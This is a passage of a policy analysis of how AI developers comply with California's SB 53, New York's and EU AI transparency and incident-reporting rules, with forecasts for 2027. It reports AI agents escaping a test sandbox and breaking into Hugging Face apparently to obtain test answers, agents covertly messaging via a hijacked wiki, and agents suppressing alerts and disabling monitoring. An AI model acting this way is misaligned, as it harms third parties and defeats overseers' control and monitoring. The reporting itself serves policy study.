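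The company must still pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. If it saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and would normally also pay a $500,000 gravity fine, it pays $200,000 if it found the violation through a regular self-audit, or $325,000 if it found it by chance.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico. Toffel and Short count nearly 3,500 facilities between 1997 and 2003. One case suggests that a firm's report can lead the regulator to its competitors. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, which showed the EPA what to look for at other companies. Soon afterwards, the EPA reached agreements with ten other telecommunications companies over 1,300 more violations.

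Toffel and Short tested whether companies that report their own violations go on to behave better. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. On average, the facilities that disclosed went on to have 20% fewer accidental toxic releases and 17% fewer inspections than would otherwise have been expected, although a former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag".

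Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean recent records. At those with earlier violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance, and inspections did not fall noticeably. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the study, concluded that self-reporting firms had improved and that the lighter scrutiny was justified. That conclusion still calls for caution, because facilities report their own accidental releases, so some of the improvement could be under-reporting, and because managers who already planned to improve may have been more willing to disclose.

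### Whether leniency lets firms buy forgiveness

Critics of immunity worry that a company could break a rule, profit from it, and then escape punishment by confessing. To limit this, the EPA takes back the profit, the Justice Department spares only one company per cartel, and the FAA still punishes deliberate violations. The penalty discount must also be small enough that companies stay careful, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

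The EPA's record also suggests that companies mostly disclose minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Most of GTE's violations were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing acid. The 91.5% depends heavily on a few companies, since three of the 137 cases account for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 violations. But proposed fines were also lower for disclosed violations, which supports the view that most were minor.

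Companies therefore seem to have used the policy to obtain forgiveness for small failures, while serious violations were mostly not covered, partly because the policy excludes those that cause serious harm. Immunity for AI developers on the EPA's or FAA's terms would likewise rarely cover incidents harmful enough to count as critical under the state laws. It would be more useful for near misses, most of which the state laws do not require developers to report.

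### Regulators that hesitate to bring the first case

Regulators can be reluctant to go first too. A lost case can show every firm where the law is weak.

In 2022 the Justice Department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn under the foreign-agent law to make him register as an agent of China. It was the department's first civil suit of this kind in more than three decades. Wynn denied that he had been an agent. A court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had been one, because under an earlier ruling the duty to register ends when the work for the foreign client ends. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024. The suit therefore publicised a way for former agents to avoid registering.

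An attorney general can sometimes expect a case to increase deterrence even if it will probably lose. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that the attorney general will punish a known violation. A win would raise their estimate to 50%, and a loss would lower it to 5%. Ignoring the cost of the case, bringing it would increase deterrence on average if the chance of winning is above one in three. But voters and journalists are more likely to blame an attorney general for losing a prominent case than for quietly declining to bring it, so a cautious attorney general may wait for much better odds.

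The three American attorneys general also have a reason to wait for one another, because New York and Illinois could learn from a California ruling without paying for the case. The first to sue will probably choose a violation that is easy to prove, such as a missing framework, and developers would learn little from that case about the risk of concealing an incident.

### What the AI laws offer a developer that reports

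| Scheme | Who else learns the reporter's identity? | What does the reporter gain? | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA aviation reports | Normally nobody outside NASA | No fine or suspension | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents |
| US antitrust leniency | Prosecutors, and often the public later | Immunity from criminal prosecution | Every company after the first; cartel leaders |
| EPA Audit Policy | The regulator, and often the public later | A 75% or 100% cut in the gravity fine | Repeat violations, serious harm |
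| California and New York AI incident reports | State officials | Confidentiality, but no promised reduction in fines | None, because reporting is compulsory |

The AI laws protect developers mainly through confidentiality, which reduces the risk that a developer that reports will lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In the two-firm example, a firm needed to be 83% confident that the other would report before doing so itself, and confidentiality lowered that threshold to 25%.

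The protection is weaker than NASA's, though. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other state agencies, and no law prevents the Attorney General from using them against the developer. Anonymity also protects ten companies less than it protects hundreds of thousands of pilots. If a summary describes an incident that killed several people, readers may easily guess whose model was involved.

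But the yearly summaries could help overcome the reluctance that remains despite confidentiality. A developer that reads that four others have reported incidents knows it would not be alone, while a summary with no reports would make it more hesitant. California's first summary is due in 2027. Until a summary shows reports from several developers, it is reasonable to subtract about ten percentage points from the expected reporting rate for incidents that stay inside a company. This adjustment is a judgement, since nobody has measured the effect directly. Incidents that outsiders already suspect need little or no adjustment, because staying silent is less likely to protect the developer.

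## Forecast for safety frameworks and model documents

Reluctance to go first matters little for safety frameworks, because the law requires every large developer to publish one and anyone can see who hasn't. The best-known developers have all published something. The disputes are about what their documents leave out and whether the developers followed them. No regulator is known to have ruled on any of these disputes.

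### Promises before the law

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary pledges to the White House, which included testing models before release, guarding model weights and reporting publicly on the models' abilities. Nine more companies signed later. An August 2025 study scored 16 companies on their pledges, and the average was 53%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The scores were based on what companies had made public, so some may have kept promises without getting credit.

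At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most of those 12 met the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI met it only with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these promises and has accused several developers of breaking them.

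The overall publication rate was 60%, but large companies published more often than small ones, as with British modern slavery statements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI all published. These eight are the American signatories that California's SB 53 is most likely to cover, although outsiders cannot confirm how much computing power each has used.

Developers were less reliable about documents for individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety summary, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Neither company broke a law, but SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the day of release.

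### What developers published under SB 53

Anthropic announced its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to do so. Google and Meta also keep public frameworks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites a September 2025 version of Google's and an October 2026 version of Meta's.

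In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under California's law. It already had a plan called the Preparedness Framework, but it is unclear which document, if any, filled the legal role between January and May. If the Preparedness Framework did, its promises were legally binding during those months. If no document did, OpenAI published its framework at least four months late.

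Reviewers have found the frameworks thin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Those criteria are much more demanding than SB 53, so a framework could score 18% and still contain everything the law requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, and that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to assess a model's risks before wide internal use rather than afterwards.

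There is no official standard for completeness yet. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice matters for OpenAI's document, which covers most of the subjects the law lists but often commits the company to little. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, sorts models into risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. That could be enough for California, but it is less likely to satisfy New York's stricter wording.

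### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of whether a developer had followed its plan came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule out the possibility because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. It therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

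OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for several safeguards when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment before the company uses the model widely in-house. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The system card supports part of this claim. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a "Safeguards Report", in which it judges whether protections are sufficient.

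OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. Its table lists each capability's risks in one column and the safeguards in another. In the cybersecurity row, the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear where OpenAI describes how a model might get around its controls. If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, the autonomy condition could also apply to the safeguard for that risk.

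But the safeguards column calls for misalignment protections at the High level without mentioning autonomy. A second table covers long-range autonomy and calls for a misalignment report if a model is also rated High in any tracked category. The requirement in the cybersecurity row would add little to that on OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the language did not look ambiguous to him. His reading is the more natural one, though a court might find OpenAI's reasonable.

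The evidence on autonomy was also weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. The same system card reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after "tens of hours of analysis". Human experts took part in that testing, so it does not prove long-range autonomy. Still, OpenAI did not assume the worst about autonomy, although it had done so about hacking when it could not rule it out.

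California's Attorney General gave no public answer on the merits. A representative told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, no public finding on the complaint is known. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of ignoring its internal policies, but the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

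### How vague wording protects a developer

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the Midas Project argued that OpenAI now needed the safeguards even under its own reading. Several experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

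The definition of Critical was again open to dispute. A model can qualify by finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, but the founder of the Midas Project conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not cover every level. A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This second test does not depend on severity, but lawyers could still argue over what counts as novel or well defended.

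A vague promise can lower a developer's expected penalty for a known breach. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attorney general knows of an apparent breach and the fine is $1 million. If the promise is precise, the attorney general sues half the time and wins 90% of those cases, so the expected penalty is $450,000. If the promise is vague, the attorney general sues a tenth of the time and wins 40% of those cases, so the expected penalty is $40,000.

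Precise promises make breaches easier to spot, although a developer can still dispute when they apply. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Outsiders could see the conflict because the limit was a single number, but xAI said the limit was not meant for coding models. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

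OpenAI did make one sacrifice that fits its promises. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause came after a public incident, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI acts under scrutiny than of how it acts without it.

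### Missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, this time about documents, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its new Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into tiers. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models, remained the foundation of its approach.

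For some risks, readers can largely infer the missing tiers from ratings under the older plan. The Frontier Governance Framework's definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 for cyberattacks largely repeat that plan's definitions of High and Critical. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3. The tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older ratings in the same way.

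The complaint is stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model can speed up AI research but has no rating for whether a model can evade human control. SB 53 counts evading control as a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to summarise their assessments of such risks in each new model's transparency report. If OpenAI assessed this risk and left out the summary, its report was incomplete. If it never made the assessment, it also failed to follow its framework.

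The company may have a defence, because the framework lets it publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". But outsiders cannot find a loss-of-control rating in the system cards, and the Midas Project noticed its absence within two weeks of Astra's launch. Outsiders can therefore check fairly easily whether the reporting is complete, even when the legal consequences are hard to determine.

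A disagreement over timing was harder to settle. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, Google published the model card a week late, but only Google knows which model its customers were using.

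### Changing the plan instead of breaking it

A developer can avoid breaking a safety commitment by withdrawing it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place for a dangerous model, but Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such a promise alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

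The change broke no law. Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The stricter promises were therefore in the voluntary document. Even if Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, it could have made the same change by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define which modifications are "material" enough to require this (DLA Piper, 2025).

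Amendments can make a compliance rate misleading. If a developer makes 20 promises, withdraws five that have become inconvenient and keeps the other 15, it scores 100% on the action test despite keeping only 75% of its original promises. Anyone scoring frameworks should record withdrawn promises separately. They should also wait 30 days after a launch before calling something a breach, because the developer may have changed its plan before the launch but not yet published the new version.

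Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, according to *The Conscience Fallacy*. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, which would settle the ambiguity in its own favour.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers amend their commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, dropping an unrealistic promise could make a developer's risk assessments more honest, though it would also weaken the developer's plan. The public also learns more from a published justification for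 a change than from a promise the company quietly ignores.

### Checking whether a report is true

Outsiders can compare two public documents, but they usually cannot tell whether either is accurate. An exception came in November 2026, when METR, with access to some of Anthropic's internal data, reviewed a risk report the company had published in August. METR concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress.

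SB 53's good-faith exemption may cover the understatement, so it is not necessarily a violation, and part of the gap could reflect what Anthropic learned after August. But the case shows that a prominent developer can publish a detailed report on time and still give readers too reassuring a picture. Someone who read only the report would probably not have noticed.

One review is not enough to calculate a truthfulness rate. Anthropic also allowed METR's review, which a developer with more to hide would be less likely to do. If firms that accept outside review are more candid than those that don't, unreviewed reports are probably less accurate on average.

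### Europe's year without enforcement

Between 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. In principle, researchers can use this period as a natural experiment to compare how firms behave with and without a possible penalty. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision during that year as very cooperative.

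The most useful measure would be the share of providers that have published a summary of their training data, because the Act requires one from every provider and anyone can check whether it exists. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count. Even with a count, it would be unclear how many providers already had to publish, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. A missing summary may therefore be lawful, as a missing audit may be under New York City's hiring law.

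OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, about nine months after the EU duties began and less than three months before the Commission could enforce them. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been preparing for enforcement. But California's law had already been in force for four months, and the timing doesn't show which deadline mattered more to OpenAI.

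The unenforced year also differs from a regime with no penalties, because every provider knew the date fines would become possible. It resembles the year American companies were given to file their ownership reports, when many waited until the deadline was close. A researcher could still look for the effect of enforcement by recording when each provider first posted its summary. If many summaries appeared between July and October 2026, the prospect of enforcement probably mattered, but if most appeared soon after each model's release, the duty alone was probably enough to get them published.

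The AI Office ended the quiet period on 24 August 2026 with its first formal letters, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler infers from them that the office expects providers to have already:

- checked whether the Act covers their models, and whether those models pose systemic risk;
- drafted the technical documentation;
- appointed a representative in the EU;
- signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

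Much of this material is private, so the letters let the office find omissions that the public cannot see, but they do not show that the answers are true. The office is not known to have fined any provider since. The letters are therefore a reason to expect more complete paperwork in Europe in 2027, but little change in what developers do.

### Probabilities for 2027

Each estimate below is the probability that a large developer covered by SB 53 will pass a given test throughout 2027, both for its framework and for the transparency report on every frontier model it releases. The base rates come from the older regimes and the White House pledges. The adjustments and resulting probabilities are the author's judgement.

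| Test | Base rate | Main reasons for adjusting (author's judgement) | Chance of passing, given a pass on the tests above | Chance of passing this test and all those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 90%, major UK companies' slavery statements | All eight likely American developers had published a framework | 95% | 95% |
| On time | 64%, clinical trials with results | System cards usually accompany a launch | 80% | 76% |
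| Complete | 47%, New York hiring audits on a second look | Skilled legal staff, but New York's stricter wording | 60% | 46% |
| True | 85%, income that others partly report | Few outside checks; METR's criticism | 75% | 34% |
| Acted upon | 53%, average score on the White House pledges | Developers write and amend their own plans | 65% | 22% |

The 90% starting rate for filing can be treated as nine firms out of ten. Adding the eight American developers, all of which published, gives 17 out of 18, or 94%. California's suit against OpenAI is not about a missing document, so it justifies cutting the expected omissions by at most a tenth, which raises the estimate to 95%. The 2027 estimate needs no adjustment for changes of government, because the attorneys general elected in November 2026 will still be in office.

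The timing estimate depends on how many models a developer releases. If each report has a 96% chance of being on time, a developer that releases five models in a year has about an 82% chance of publishing every report on time, and one that releases ten has about a 66% chance. The most active developers will therefore be more likely to have at least one late report, even if they are no more careless than the others.

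The 47% for completeness is the lowest plausible reading of the Comptroller's figures. AI developers have more lawyers than most employers, and they have had a year of practice. But from January 2027 a framework must also meet New York's stricter wording, and OpenAI's missing loss-of-control ratings show that even a leading developer can leave gaps.

The last two estimates are the least certain. The 85% for truth comes from American tax data on income that others partly report to the authorities. A developer that outside evaluators sometimes test is in roughly the same position as a taxpayer with such income, but the estimate should be lower because evaluators see less than a bank does and each transparency report contains many claims. The 53% for the pledges is an average score rather than a share of firms, so it is only a rough guide to how many developers will follow their plans. It should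 be higher because developers can now write promises that are easy to keep. If both estimates could be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, the share of developers that pass all five tests lies between 11% and 37%.

Few of the failures are likely to lead to a penalty. Two public complaints in 2026 produced no known action under SB 53, and California sued OpenAI under other laws. In the author's judgement, there is about a 15% chance that a state attorney general will seek a fine in 2027 over a framework that is missing, incomplete, false or not followed, and about a 5% chance that a developer will pay one that year.

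## Forecast for incident reports

Outsiders can rarely tell when an incident report is missing, though they can notice a missing risk tier. Even when an incident becomes public, it can be hard to tell whether the law required a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and OpenAI announced it, but California concluded that the event fell below the threshold for a report under SB 53.

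### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois share four categories of critical safety incident, and only one of them requires no harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if two other conditions are also met.

A developer must report a model's deception only if it occurs "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that tests whether its model will lie therefore need not report every lie.

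The EU's definition is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

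| | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Any injury, if it follows from loss of control or tampering with model weights; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or one case of serious harm |
| Damage to property | More than $1 billion | "Serious" harm, with no fixed sum |
| A cyberattack by a model that injures nobody | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose, or the damage passed $1 billion | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice |
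| Models not yet released | Covered | Disputed |

European developers have little official help in applying these words. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models. The Commission has published a reporting form for that duty, and the law firm act legal notes that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

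### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

During an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. It said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand the incident (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How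 OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A fuller report followed on 26 August.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the breach. The European Parliament's lead member on AI complained that legislators had found out from a corporate blog. But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned online article. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office. Both accounts can be true, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and would not automatically pass a confidential notice on to Parliament.

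OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It therefore probably notified the Commission shortly before its post of 21 July, when the Commission could not yet fine developers for failing to report. This is modest evidence that a developer will report without the threat of a penalty, though the Commission would gain the power to fine less than two weeks later and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly.

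### Whether the law required a report

California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording makes that view easy to defend. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take that category one condition at a time:

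- **Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and early public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
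- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, so KQED overstates it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

One can also reasonably argue that the third condition was met. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's models did both. California could have read its law broadly and argued that the breach demonstrated the risk the legislature had in mind. Because it did not, developers can expect the state to read the law narrowly in similar cases, at least until a court or the legislature changes that reading.

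Arnold and Llerena object that this definition depends on whether a model was deceptive and whether it had become more dangerous, which officials would need a report to find out. They want developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. One objection is that this could produce too many reports, since a single developer may lose control of test agents dozens of times a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise the less urgent incidents in periodic reports.

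Bastians and Herbosch judge that the breach was reportable in Europe but warn that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports their judgment about this breach, because an incident can be reportable without deception or a risk of catastrophe. The Code of Practice that OpenAI signed also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in itself.

The main counterargument is that the duties in Article 55 may not cover unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. If the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, the Commission could rely on that, but a later incident might involve only unreleased models. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*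 asks the Commission to clarify how it will treat such cases.

The wiki incident shows another gap in self-reporting. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. The company also promised a framework for disclosing such events (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

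The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI filed an EU incident report anyway. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

### What disclosure cost OpenAI

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and those of 14 other states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve 11 categories of material, protect whistleblowers and stop running tests of this kind until it could show it could control them. Several of the categories quote OpenAI's own post, so the post helped investigators decide what to ask for.

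None of the 15 states has an AI incident-reporting law like California's. A developer that correctly concludes it owes no report under SB 53 can therefore still face legal trouble in other states if it describes the incident publicly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further that month and subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

Also in August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's request may be sincere, but it is also consistent with first-mover reluctance, since a company that has already disclosed its failures loses less by comparison if its rivals must disclose theirs.

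California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption lists unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of another statute to support its claim. But the complaint's opening summary contains no allegation that OpenAI failed to file an incident report.

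These are the state's main allegations that bear on reporting, and no court has tested them:

- OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
- It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the breach, that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
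- It misled customers and the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored.
- It refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes his description of an "extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

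The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the judge instead counted each of 100,000 Californians who had read misleading statements, the total would be $500 million. The older law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, which was written for AI developers.

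### What other developers will learn about candour

OpenAI's rivals could easily conclude that disclosure is dangerous. Bonta used OpenAI's voluntary statements against it. These included its October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report on how capable models are becoming harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that, while reporting stayed voluntary, companies that disclosed information would attract more scrutiny than those that did not.

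OpenAI could not have kept the breach quiet for long. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and, according to Axios, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Reporters also reached insiders quickly. The attorneys general's letter cites a Reuters article, published three days after OpenAI's post, in which people familiar with the company's training practices described problems with its monitoring. A denial, or a long silence followed by exposure, would probably have hurt OpenAI more than the announcement did.

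The suit also punishes partial disclosure more than full disclosure. Much of its force comes from the gap between 80 and 27, which would not exist if the developer had disclosed every incident. But a developer can also avoid such a gap by defining "loss of control" narrowly and keeping fewer records, so that it has a smaller number to give investigators. This is easier than publishing more, and it is hard to detect.

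OpenAI kept disclosing after the August letter. Before the suit, it published its full report, confirmed the wiki incident and revealed the monitoring failures. Other companies have disclosed less. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not. Those four may have had nothing to disclose, but if OpenAI is right that every major lab has the same problem, they had not publicly reported it.

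The suit is still weak evidence about the risk of hiding an incident, but it shows that a subpoena can reveal internal incidents. An attorney general needs a reason to send one, and a developer whose incidents have all stayed private gives none. Under the earlier rule for cases about something other than the reporting failure, the suit lowers expected omissions in the forecast by at most a tenth.

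### What California's first summary can reveal

The first anonymised summary from the Office of Emergency Services, due from 1 January 2027, should show roughly how many incidents the office reviewed, and perhaps what kinds. It will not show which developers reported, which incidents they left out, or whether the reports were accurate.

Even if the total is above zero, the incidents may not all have come from developers, because members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which may choose to review them. Reports can also contain little detail, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office need not publish a breakdown by internal use, although that would be the most useful figure for judging whether developers report events that nobody else can see.

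California's count of AI incidents may omit the Hugging Face breach, the year's best-known AI incident, because the state considers it below the threshold. The monitoring failures that OpenAI announced in October are a better test. They occurred in agents the company was using internally, so they fit the first two conditions of the deception category more closely than the breach did, though it is unclear whether they raised catastrophic risk enough to qualify. The filings are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI reported the failures.

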